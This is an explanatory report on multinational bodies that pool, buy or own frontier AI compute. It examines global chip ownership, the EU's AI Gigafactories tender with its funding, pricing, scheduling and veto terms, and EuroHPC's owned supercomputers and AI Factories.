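# Multinational bodies that pool, buy or license frontier AI compute

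## What would these bodies do, and who holds the compute now?

A multinational compute body is an organisation through which several states jointly obtain, share or control the computing power that advanced artificial intelligence needs. The European Union has begun to build one version, with a tender for "AI Gigafactories", very large data centres where public authorities would buy computing time from private operators. Most other versions are still proposals. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, uses the term "compute coalition" for groups of countries that pool computing resources, infrastructure and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. Chatham House uses the term loosely, applying it both to the EU's plan and to a Brazilian programme of 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, which does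 not require a body that can commit computing hardware.

Private companies own most of the machines, which is a problem for nearly all the more ambitious plans. A body may hold a legal right to machines in someone else's building.

### Compute, chips and chip-hours

Compute is processing capacity. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and both training and using it require arithmetic on them. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the output is useful. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference, and each answer takes more arithmetic. Ordinary processors are too slow for either job at scale, so developers use accelerators, which are chips specialised in doing many simple calculations at once, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Large-scale training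 and deployment often take thousands of accelerators in a single data centre, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

Training and inference give states different reasons to combine. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, as Abecassis, Barry and colleagues observe in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford-led proposal for a group of mid-sized powers to train their own models. Ten states can therefore share the cost of training one model. Inference costs rise with the number of users, so ten states that buy together must still pay for all their users' inference, and can hope at most for a better price or a safer supply. In practice, a developer needs a lot of compute for both. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference,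 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Buyers also need a common unit, because accelerators differ so much. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose data underlie most public figures on the subject, counts in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

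A chip-hour is one accelerator used for one hour. Germany's public supercomputer JUPITER, which has 24,000 GPUs, provides about 17 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. The amount of computation in a chip-hour depends on the chip. A TPUv7 can do more than twice as much arithmetic in an hour as an H100, so a contract that specifies the hours but not the chip lets the seller deliver old hardware.

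H100-equivalents solve only part of this, because the unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. By one of the measures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Newly sold computing power doubles every nine months, according to the same page. If that continues and a body buys the same amount every quarter, its share of new supply will fall to one-sixteenth of its starting level in three years. The threshold for "frontier compute", meaning enough to train or serve the most capable models of the day, rises at something like this speed.

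### The parties who can refuse an hour

Suppose a body of ten European states buys an hour on one Nvidia chip, in a data centre that an American cloud company runs in Portugal. At least six parties could have refused or still can.

Nvidia designed the chip and chose whom to sell it to. Its products make up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a buyer it turns away has few other suppliers. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the chip, as it does nearly every leading AI chip. TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI considers memory perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

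Nvidia and TSMC can refuse to supply a chip before it provides any computing time, but neither can easily take it back once it is running in Portugal. Sastry and colleagues discuss remote controls built into the hardware, among other ideas, but warn that some of these ideas still need basic research. A refusal affects the buyer when the chip needs replacing, which is fairly soon. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

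The operator can cut off a user immediately because it controls the building, the network and the customer accounts. Sastry and colleagues treat this physical control as one of the main differences between compute and the other ingredients of AI, since data and algorithms are easy to copy. Abecassis and colleagues fear that foreign operators would cut off access if geopolitical rivalry grew, or would tamper with the models on their machines, and they advise a multinational partnership to rent as little as possible over time. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have become leading developers while owning very little of the hardware they use, renting it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. They are, however, among those companies' largest customers and are under the same government. A European public body would be a smaller customer under a different government.

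A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts of electricity at full load, or roughly 2,000 with cooling and other equipment, so the hour in Portugal uses about two kilowatt-hours and a site with 100,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts. Grid companies put applicants in a queue and rarely refuse them. The model in Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* ranks the time it takes to get power above energy prices and tax incentives, the factors policymakers usually discuss.

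Portugal, the host state, grants the permits and could close the site or claim its capacity in an emergency. But hosting the machines gives a state less control than it seems to. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is due to host Stargate UAE, one of the largest data centres in the world, and Chatham House notes that the country depends on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI to build it.

The last party is the home government, whose law binds a company because it is based there. Nvidia and the cloud operator have the same home government, so a single order from Washington could stop both the computing time a body rents now and the chips it would buy to replace it. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025, and loosened them later that year. The rules targeted China,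 but any foreign buyer can see how often the terms change. Enforcement is incomplete, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. Smuggling is of little use to a public body, which can hardly buy chips illegally.

### Who holds it

Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. These widely cited shares come from Epoch AI's count of known GPU clusters as of May 2025, which is far from complete. The Blueprint's own chart, from October 2025, shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, although Google alone held around 5 million at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses the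 cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that many clusters serve customers elsewhere through the cloud, so "controls" is too strong a word for a count by location.

Two newer estimates start from chip sales and customs records, which catch much more of the total.

| What Epoch AI counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
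| Chips by the country where they ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10%, including chips made in China |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for the five largest cloud and internet firms alone | just over 5%, without smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad |

The check barely changes the American share but lowers the Chinese share. The similar figures of 72% and 71% cover different chips, because American firms own data centres abroad and smaller American companies own chips at home. The concentration is increasing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

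China's compute remains the hardest to measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% by electrical power, a measure that presumably raises its share because its chips do less work per watt. Two separate estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and remote access, but ChinaTalk considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten.

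The EU matters most here, but there is little evidence of its current share of compute. The Blueprint's chart has no separate entry for the EU, and the roughly 5% in the *Compute Forecast* is a projection for Europe in 2031. Five per cent is therefore only a reasonable guess at the EU's share today.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total. Governments own little, even where they pay or lobby for data centres. Investment that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of that compute.

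Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 GPUs, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error. JUPITER's 24,000 GPUs, each roughly comparable to an H100, amount to less than 2% of OpenAI's total.

### Why governments want such a body

Independence is the reason governments give most openly. During the United Nations meetings of September 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment in a "third way", according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. In February he had conceded that France was behind the United States and China but insisted that it was in the race and had the computing capacity, talent and capital it needed (Business Today, 2026).

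Full independence in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years, according to an estimate cited by GZERO Media. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats some dependence as unavoidable. It lists shared sovereignty as one option, alongside specialising in part of the supply chain, siding with a superpower, and spreading purchases across suppliers.

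Access is a more modest aim. A state may accept foreign machines but still want a promise that nobody will switch them off or serve it last. Most large AI companies say publicly that they want more chips than they can get, so being served last is a real possibility.

Researchers make the arguments about price and safety more than ministers do. Abecassis and colleagues expect dependent states to face worse terms of trade and pooling to spread the fixed costs. A joint buyer is unlikely to push prices down as well while chips are scarce. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, while the EU has committed a total of more than €20 billion to shared AI infrastructure, according to the Blueprint. On safety, Sastry and colleagues argue that a public authority could use large clusters to monitor dangerous training runs and stop them, because the clusters are visible, countable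 and easy to close off. They add that using these powers could also leak commercial secrets and concentrate control in a few hands.

These aims call for different members. A body meant to secure independence would leave the United States out, but one that polices dangerous training runs would achieve little without it because so many of the chips are there.

### Powers and legal forms

States could give a compute body any of seven powers, alone or in combination.

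| Power | What the body does | What it requires of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pool members' machines | Shares out time on computers that members already control | Public centres accept outside users and a common queue; private operators do nothing |
| Buy time | Purchases compute access time, now or through an off-take agreement before the site exists | Willingness to sell, then delivery hour by hour |
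| Own machines | Buys accelerators and houses them | Nothing if the body runs the site itself; otherwise a hosting contract |
| Hold a right of option | Buys capacity before anyone else may | Notice of all new capacity, and no other sale until the body has decided |
| Hold an exclusive right to contract | Concludes every valid supply contract | An end to direct deals with customers |
| Keep a reserve | Stores chips, or pays for hours that stay free until an emergency | For stored chips, space and power on the day; for hours, idle machines or customers it can displace |
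| License use | Decides who may hold or use compute above a set amount | Reports on large customers, refusal of unlicensed ones, access for inspectors |

Pooling and buying depend on consent, which money can often secure. Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggests that middle powers commit to buying from one another's suppliers, which would give those suppliers anchor customers, early buyers whose commitments help to raise finance. A body that owns its compute no longer depends on an outside operator, but it still depends on the chip designer, the grid and governments. The option, the exclusive right and the licence override an operator's own choices, so they need a law that a court will enforce against the operator. The Euratom Supply Agency, the European body for nuclear fuel, holds both an option and an exclusive right under its founding treaty.

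The legal form therefore limits which powers a body can have. A treaty organisation, such as the physics laboratory CERN, has its own legal personality, budget and staff. Its members can give it authority over their companies if they pass laws to match, usually after years of negotiation and ratification. The EU can act faster through a joint undertaking, a body that the Council creates by regulation to run research and technology programmes. The Union, member states and sometimes companies finance it together. One example is EuroHPC, which buys European public supercomputers. Under a joint procurement agreement, states can run one tender without having to create a new body, and the resulting contracts bind only those who sign them. A fund, which is money with rules for spending it, can buy computing hours or a stake in a data centre, but it has no authority over an operator that declines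 to sell. Even a treaty organisation's authority ends at its members' borders. A treaty among the ten states could oblige the American cloud company to open its halls in Portugal, but not those in Virginia.

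## What does a public buyer get when it purchases compute time from private operators?

Buying compute time is the easiest power for a compute body to have, because it needs only a willing seller. The European Union is now trying this with billions of euros. On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which until then had mainly bought supercomputers, opened a tender for up to seven AI Gigafactories. Private consortia will build and run the sites. The EU and its member states will buy some of the computing time for five years, at a price agreed before the sites are built.

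The first use of this off-take agreement is financial. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, which is far more than the public side intends to pay. The public authorities act as an anchor customer, while the consortium takes on the building, the electricity bill and most of the risk. EuroHPC JU's launch statement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion.

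The public buyer gets compute time equal, at a plausible price, to about a tenth of each site's minimum capacity. It can also veto some changes of ownership and some foreign users. The operator still controls the schedule.

### From the regulation to the contract

EuroHPC JU first needed a wider mandate, which Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150 gave it in January 2026. Under Article 12b, it selects gigafactories through a joint procurement with participating states, and each host state promises its share of the money in advance.

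Eighteen member states then signed a joint procurement agreement. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as participants in Lot 1, for medium-sized sites, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain in Lot 2, for large ones. Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden contribute to Lot 1. EuroHPC JU acts as the states' agent. It runs the tender, signs the contracts in their name and manages those contracts, so each operator deals with a single buyer.

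Only the half that the EU pays for is shared. A host state's money buys time at the site on its own territory. France, for example, has promised €100 million for the project that wins on French soil, to serve French administrations, researchers and hospitals. A state that ends up without a site may buy time at a site in another state, but is not obliged to.

The states also pay, but EuroHPC JU told them in guidance issued before the call that they would have no role in the evaluation. This was partly so that nobody could attribute the choice of winner to a state, since EU law restricts the subsidies that a government may give to companies. The separation is incomplete, because the participating states have seats on the EuroHPC JU Governing Board, which makes the award.

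Each winner signs two contracts at the same time. The framework contract sets the general terms for six and a half years, and the first specific contract commits money to a stated purchase. The winner then has up to 18 months to install the machines. Five years of service and payments begin once the site has passed a technical audit, so the public buyer pays nothing if the site never opens. According to EuroHPC JU's preliminary slides, *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), the operator may bill at the end of each quarter for what it delivered in that quarter.

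### Firm money and expected money

The tender has two lots and two phases. All chip numbers are minimums in H100-equivalents.

| Per project | Lot 1 (four projects) | Lot 2 (three projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU payment for the expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
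| National payment | at least equal to the EU's | at least equal to the EU's |

Only the first phase has firm funding. The EU will contribute €1 billion (four times €100 million plus three times €200 million), and national governments must add at least as much. The remaining €4 billion from the EU depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which the member states have not yet agreed. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) compares the firm €1 billion with a headline figure of €30 billion for the whole programme.

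The framework contract does not oblige the EU to buy anything in the second phase. A consortium has to present a binding plan for the expansion, but the twelve months it has to carry out the plan start only when the new funding arrives. If the funding never arrives, a Lot 1 "gigafactory" could remain a site of 25,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of JUPITER, unless its owners expand it for other customers.

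A second limit, which applies in both phases, caps the EU's payment at 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. The compromise text of the Council of the EU (2025) includes the same cap. Equipment means chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and the basic software, but not the building, general utilities or running costs. With the national match, public purchases can reach 34% of equipment spending.

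The percentage may matter more than the fixed sums. A Lot 2 consortium has to spend almost €1.18 billion on equipment to receive the full €200 million from the EU, and the payment shrinks if it spends less. EuroHPC JU rates one chip in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system at 7.26 H100-equivalents, so about 5,500 chips meet the opening minimum of 40,000 H100-equivalents. A consortium that bought only that many would have to spend some €213,000 per chip, including network, storage and cooling, to get the full payment. Bidders who want all the money therefore have a reason to build well above the minimum.

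### How many chips the money keeps busy

In the first phase of a Lot 2 site, the EU and the host state each pay €200 million. At an assumed price of €2 per hour for one H100-equivalent, the combined €400 million buys 200 million chip-hours. Five years have 43,800 hours, so this is enough to run about 4,570 chips continuously for five years, or 11% of the 40,000 minimum.

The €2 is an assumption, because the bidders will set the real price. In the tender specifications, EuroHPC JU illustrates the scoring with made-up prices of €2.00 to €2.50 an hour for a managed computing platform and €2.80 to €3.50 for ready-made AI services. Lot 2 buys the two in a ratio of 60 to 40, which gives an average of €2.32 to €2.90. If these averages were prices per H100-equivalent, the result would change as follows.

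| Average price per hour | Chip-hours bought | Chips busy for five years | Share of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.00 | 400 million | 9,130 | 23% |
| €2.00 | 200 million | 4,570 | 11% |
| €2.32 | 172 million | 3,940 | 10% |
| €2.90 | 138 million | 3,150 | 8% |

At €2 per H100-hour, the €2 billion in firm public funding for all seven sites would pay for about 22,800 H100-equivalents running continuously for five years. That combined capacity is slightly less than that of the JUPITER supercomputer.

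Payments worth a third of the equipment buy only a tenth of the hours, partly because an hourly price also has to cover the building, electricity, staff, interest, profit and unsold hours. Even so, a minimum-sized Lot 2 site that sold every hour at €2 would take in €3.5 billion over five years, about three times the equipment spending at which the full public payment becomes available. That margin is wide, and €2 may turn out to be a high price.

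EuroHPC JU expects a discount for its early commitment, but price counts for only a quarter of the final score. Half depends on technical quality, impact and financial soundness, and the last quarter on the size of the site and the quality of its services. The cheapest bidder gets full marks for price, while a bidder twice as expensive gets half and so loses 12.5 of the 100 points. In Lot 2, it can win back ten of these by planning for 70,000 chips at the opening and 200,000 later instead of the minimums. If this bidder won, the public buyer would get half as many hours for its money, from a much larger site.

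### What counts as an hour

EuroHPC JU also defines an H100-equivalent differently from Epoch AI. Epoch AI uses only 8-bit operations and rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU combines seven number formats, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, adjusts for memory speed, and rates the same chip at 3.34. Most of the gap comes from the 4-bit formats, because they carry 22.5% of the weight and the H100 scores zero on them.

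A bidder could therefore meet the Lot 2 minimum with about 12,000 TPUv7s, which Epoch AI would count as roughly 27,500 H100-equivalents. The number of chips in the example would fall from 4,570 to about 3,140. EuroHPC JU's number may be the better measure for a service that runs models in 4-bit arithmetic, but a laboratory that trains in 8 or 16 bits would get noticeably less work from each hour than the unit's name implies.

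The buyer gets software along with access to the machines. EuroHPC JU divides the service into three layers. Layer 1 gives expert teams access to the hardware and the tools to manage a cluster. Layer 2 adds a managed environment in which developers can build, train and adjust models. Layer 3 provides finished services, such as models ready to answer questions or process documents, and suits public administrations and small companies. At first, Lot 1 sites will deliver half their compute time as Layers 1 and 2 and half as Layer 3, while Lot 2 sites will deliver 60% as Layers 1 and 2 and 40% as Layer 3, with some room for adjustment.

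This mix makes the purchase useful to a town hall or a hospital, which could do little with accelerators alone. It also leaves less compute for model builders. Of the 4,570 chips in the example, about 2,740 would be open to research groups and developers at first. A group that wants only Layer 1 still pays the Layer 2 price.

Prices can change over the years, and the buyer carries part of that risk. The first contract appears to fix its price for the full five years, so if the market price of an equivalent hour halves by the third year, the public side will be paying twice the going rate. For later contracts EuroHPC JU has a formula:

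new price = 0.8 × old price × (change in producer prices) × (change in rental prices for AI chips) + 0.2 × old price

Producer prices here are those for electronics and energy, weighted equally. The rental index follows public hourly rates for three accelerators, from Nvidia, AMD and Google. If rental prices halve and producer prices stay level, the public price falls by 40%, because a fifth of it is fixed. If rental prices double, the formula raises the public price by 80%. But EuroHPC JU also promises that the cost per unit of performance will not rise above the original level. That promise presumably overrides the formula, though an operator facing a loss at the old price would have good reason to argue that the formula should apply.

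According to the slides, the public authorities may also resell their hours or pass them on, so a ministry that has bought too many does not have to let them lapse.

### Who decides when a large job runs

For most users, it hardly matters whether their compute hours come today or tomorrow, or on which machines. But training a large model requires thousands of chips working together for weeks, so hours scattered among other customers' jobs can't be used for it.

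In the Lot 2 example, the public side owns 40 million chip-hours a year. It could use them up in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, by running on all 40,000 chips at the site. This would be the most valuable way to receive the hours for a national laboratory that wants to train one large model a year, but the operator would have to clear every other customer off the machines for those six weeks.

For exceptionally heavy jobs, the consortium has to provide EuroHPC JU with a single undivided block of machines only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", and the two sides settle the details by mutual agreement. EuroHPC JU therefore has no right to demand the block, and a fully booked operator can truthfully say that it tried to provide one. A firm right would cost more, since the operator would have to leave machines idle or have contracts that let it interrupt other customers' jobs.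 But the clause protects the public buyer least when computing time is scarcest, and a large training run is the job for which it would most need a gigafactory.

### What the public side can veto

EuroHPC JU's purchase gives it some powers that an ordinary customer would not have. Every consortium needs a coordinator controlled by EU entities or citizens, and the coordinator must actually lead the project. The American cloud company in the earlier example from Portugal could join a consortium but not lead it. The hosting entity, which runs the machines, must be established in a member state, but the requirement of EU control seems to apply only to the coordinator. A European subsidiary of an American company might therefore qualify as host if it could convince the evaluators that the site would not be subject to foreign law.

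A Public Governance Body oversees each gigafactory, with one representative from the Commission and one from each national authority that pays. Substantial changes to the site's ownership, finances or legal structure require its approval, as do significant changes of purpose and access by users from outside the EU who raise security concerns. According to the slides, the consortium also may not move the processors elsewhere without EuroHPC JU's consent. Together these rules can stop a consortium from selling the site to an unwelcome buyer or shipping the chips to a better-paying market, but they don't set the order in which users' jobs run.

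Screening of users covers the whole site, including capacity that a commercial customer resells. The other sovereignty rules have a large exception. Anchor customers, including hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies, most of them American), may run their part of the machines as they see fit, and the services they sell there need not meet the requirements on data location and European control of operations. The provisions creating this exception do not limit how much of a site it may cover.

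The German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), objected to such arrangements before the tender opened. In a March 2026 letter, it asked the EU to exclude consortia in which hyperscalers hold a dominant or controlling position. The association also wanted European users to have priority, and said it was inconsistent to offer publicly funded capacity to the companies whose market power the programme is meant to counterbalance.

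The tender's rule on coordinators goes about halfway toward meeting the first demand. EuroHPC JU decided against the second, reasoning that large cloud companies can help a gigafactory start early and cover its costs, especially in the first phase. It asks bidders for a plan, with dates, to broaden their customer base afterwards.

The numbers support EuroHPC JU on this point. If public money buys a tenth of a site's capacity, other customers must buy the rest, and few European companies can commit to ten thousand chips for several years. Buying half the capacity of a minimum-sized Lot 2 site at €2 an hour would take €1.75 billion of public money instead of €400 million. But KI Bundesverband is right that a site could satisfy every rule on European leadership while American cloud companies used most of its machines. The tender would then have produced buildings and management in Europe but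 little new computing capacity outside the hyperscalers' control.

A bid's eligibility depends on location and the coordinator's ownership, while most of the other safeguards earn points. The heading for strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty makes up just 6% of the final score, though the technical evaluation covers some of the same matters. A bid fails on this heading only if it scores below a minimum mark.

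Software raises a related problem. An open letter from March 2026 on the site of the ADR Association (2026), which represents the AI, data and robotics sector, puts the highest risk of lock-in at the layers where users manage their jobs, store models and connect applications. Open standards for these layers already exist, and the letter urges the EU to require them from the start, before the technology becomes hard to change. EuroHPC JU encourages open standards and open-source software, but requires a European-controlled software stack only by the fourth year after opening, and the first contract pays for five years. By then, many public users may have built their work around other software, which would give the operator an advantage in negotiating the next price.

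### If the operator does not deliver

A private operator may provide poor service, give its best machines to someone else, or never finish the site. Payment in arrears protects the public buyer's money in all these cases, but it does less to protect the access to compute that the buyer wanted.

Lot 2's €400 million comes to €20 million a quarter for ten million chip-hours, or €2 an hour. Suppose chips become scarce and another customer offers €3. The operator would gain €10 million a quarter, even after losing the public payment, by breaking its promise and selling the public hours to that customer. Only a penalty larger than that gain, or the fear of losing the expansion money, would deter it. The expansion money for a Lot 2 site could reach €1.6 billion, including the national share. The fear of losing it is a strong deterrent until the expansion funding is settled in the next EU budget,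 and a rather weak one afterwards.

The size of the penalty is therefore one of the most important numbers in the arrangement. EuroHPC JU leaves service levels to an agreement within the model framework contract, and its slides about that contract give no figures for uptime, penalties or default. In earlier guidance, it told governments that a consortium that failed to complete the agreed project would probably face penalty clauses or even termination. Small shortfalls matter too, because each percentage point of downtime removes two million of the 200 million hours, worth €4 million at €2 an hour.

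The members of a consortium are jointly liable, so the buyer can pursue any of them for the whole contract. The General Court of the EU hears disputes under EU law, and appeals go to the Court of Justice. A contractor must report any change in its ownership at once, and the contract may have to end if the contractor comes under the control of an ineligible country. The United States is eligible, so an American takeover would not necessarily be a problem for an ordinary member, although it would be for the coordinator.

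Terminating the contract is a poor remedy for a buyer that needs the service. The buyer stops paying but also loses the computing time, and building a replacement of the same size would take many months. A court can award damages, but the money arrives long after the research project or public service has stopped.

The operator may also be unable to deliver the compute, because it depends on its own suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure "seamless access" to hardware, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. BTW Media, a trade publication, points out that these letters are neither orders nor delivery guarantees. Consortia that buy American processors must ensure that the site complies with American restrictions on their use, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for immunity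 from foreign law.

### Delays and the first bids

The programme has run late from the beginning. Draft slides in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories State of Play & Way Forward* (2025) show that the Governing Board was discussing up to five sites in May 2025. EuroHPC JU later planned to publish the call in February 2026, then in early July, and published it on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November.

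That deadline was also postponed. Bids for Lot 2 are now due on 3 December 2026. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and confirm their funding. Consortia that had already uploaded a draft or finished bid for either lot must submit it again.

The reason for the delay shows a weakness in the design, which makes every project depend on national funding. A consortium can bid only for a site in a country whose government has made a formal commitment, and EuroHPC JU cannot award a contract without firm national money. A parliament that postpones its budget can therefore hold up a project that has land, electricity and investors. If a government funds only the best project on its territory, the second-best cannot win, even if it outscores bids from other countries.

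The evaluation was to take about seven weeks, according to the June slides. On that schedule, decisions could come in late January 2027 for Lot 2 and late March for Lot 1. With 18 months to install the machines, the last sites would open in autumn 2028 or later. The minimum chip counts stay fixed in the meantime, so if new supply keeps doubling every nine months, a site of 25,000 H100-equivalents will by then equal a share of new supply about one-seventh as large as when the tender opened.

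EuroHPC JU treats bids as confidential and will disclose nothing about the award until it has notified the bidders, so the price of an hour of public compute time is unlikely to be known before 2027. The size of the whole purchase depends on that price.

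## Does owning the machines end the dependence on operators?

EuroHPC JU, the buyer in the gigafactory tender, already owns supercomputers. Because it bought the machines instead of hours on them, operators cannot sell its hours to a higher bidder. But it still relies on national computing centres to run all the machines, most of which use American chips. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network from 1964, was similarly dependent. Its members jointly owned the satellites, but an American company managed them and American rockets launched them.

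### Who pays, owns and operates

The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC JU separates roles that a cloud company combines. EuroHPC JU buys and owns the largest machines. The EU budget covers up to half of the purchase price and half of the running costs, and the host state, or a group of states that share the machine, pays the rest. A hosting entity, usually a national supercomputing centre, provides the building and staff and operates the machine. For mid-range machines, the EU pays up to 35%, and EuroHPC JU shares ownership with the national authorities.

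*Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) extended full ownership to "AI-optimised" supercomputers, which are designed mainly for training large models. It also created AI Factories, which combine such a machine, or the AI section of an older one, with a data centre and specialists who help companies use it.

MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg is a typical case. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the machine will cost €80 million including installation and maintenance, and the EU will pay half. LuxProvide, the national supercomputing centre, will operate it. The Italian firm E4 will assemble it from Dell servers with 1,008 Nvidia GPUs.

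If all those GPUs ran without a break for five years, they would provide about 44 million chip-hours at €1.81 each, excluding electricity, building and staff. These Nvidia Blackwell chips do more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so an H100-equivalent hour would cost under €0.90. That is less than half the €2 assumed for the gigafactories, though the €2 also has to cover electricity, building and staff. The owner also pays for idle hours, so if the chips were used only half the time, each hour of use would cost €3.62.

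### How the EU and the host divide the time

EuroHPC JU will own all of MeluXina-AI but control only about half of its computing time. Under the regulation, the EU's share of the hours is proportional to its share of the costs, up to 50% on the largest and AI-optimised machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The host state, or the group of states behind the host, gets the rest. JUPITER has 24,000 GPUs, so the EU can use at most the equivalent of 12,000 GPUs running all year.

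EuroHPC JU has to sign a hosting agreement, which sets the terms of service, before it starts buying the machine, when it can still choose another host. The agreement covers service quality, liability and how hours are counted. It also requires the host to deliver an audit of the use of those hours every January. The Court of Justice of the EU hears any dispute. Once the machine is running, EuroHPC JU has a weaker bargaining position, because moving a supercomputer to another centre would be slow and expensive.

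EuroHPC JU's Governing Board sets the rules for the EU's share of machine time. Public researchers and small companies working on their own innovations use the machines free of charge. Commercial users pay market prices and may take up no more than 20% of the EU's time. If the EU asks for time for a health or climate emergency, a crisis or its own defence, the executive director must grant direct access. At a gigafactory, by contrast, the operator only has to make its best efforts to free a large block of machines.

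EuroHPC JU must wait at least five years after an AI-optimised machine passes its acceptance test before it can transfer the machine to its host, sell it or scrap it. A host that takes over the machine pays its remaining value. By then the machine may not be worth much for frontier work, which typically uses a chip for only about four years.

### How users apply, and why some are turned away

Companies apply for AI Factory time through three access modes. *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4I, gives their sizes and waiting times.

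| Access mode | GPU-hours | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

The small awards go to eligible applicants in order of arrival, while reviewers assess the large ones. A separate call serves scientists and EU-funded projects. Industrial AI can use at most 30% of EuroHPC JU's overall time, according to June slides from the ADR Association (2025). The system suits a start-up that wants to adapt an existing model, but the largest award, 2.4 million GPU-hours, would keep only about 274 GPUs busy for a year, or 1,100 for three months.

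EuroHPC JU now has 19 AI Factories around 12 supercomputers and a budget of €8.2 billion through 2027 (Marchandon, *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*, Reuters, August 2026). Its infrastructure head, Evangelos Floros, told reporters that it has to reject some applications because it cannot meet demand. He expected the shortage to ease as new systems opened from late 2026.

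An owner with too few machines has to turn users away itself and cannot expand quickly. EuroHPC JU chose Luxembourg as a host in December 2024, opened the tender for MeluXina-AI in February 2026 and signed the contract in July, with installation due to begin in the autumn. A buyer of cloud time could add capacity much sooner, if a provider had any to sell.

The machines are also too scattered for the largest jobs. The most powerful AI Factories have up to 25,000 advanced processors. In a 2025 draft of the gigafactory rules, the Council of the EU considered this enough only for "middle-range" models and expected the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many processors in one facility.

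### The share reserved for EUROPA

The Governing Board can give strategic projects access outside the ordinary queue. The European Commission offered this kind of access as the prize in its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a European model with at least 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). The winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC JU's overall computing capacity for a year, on one or more AI-optimised machines (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

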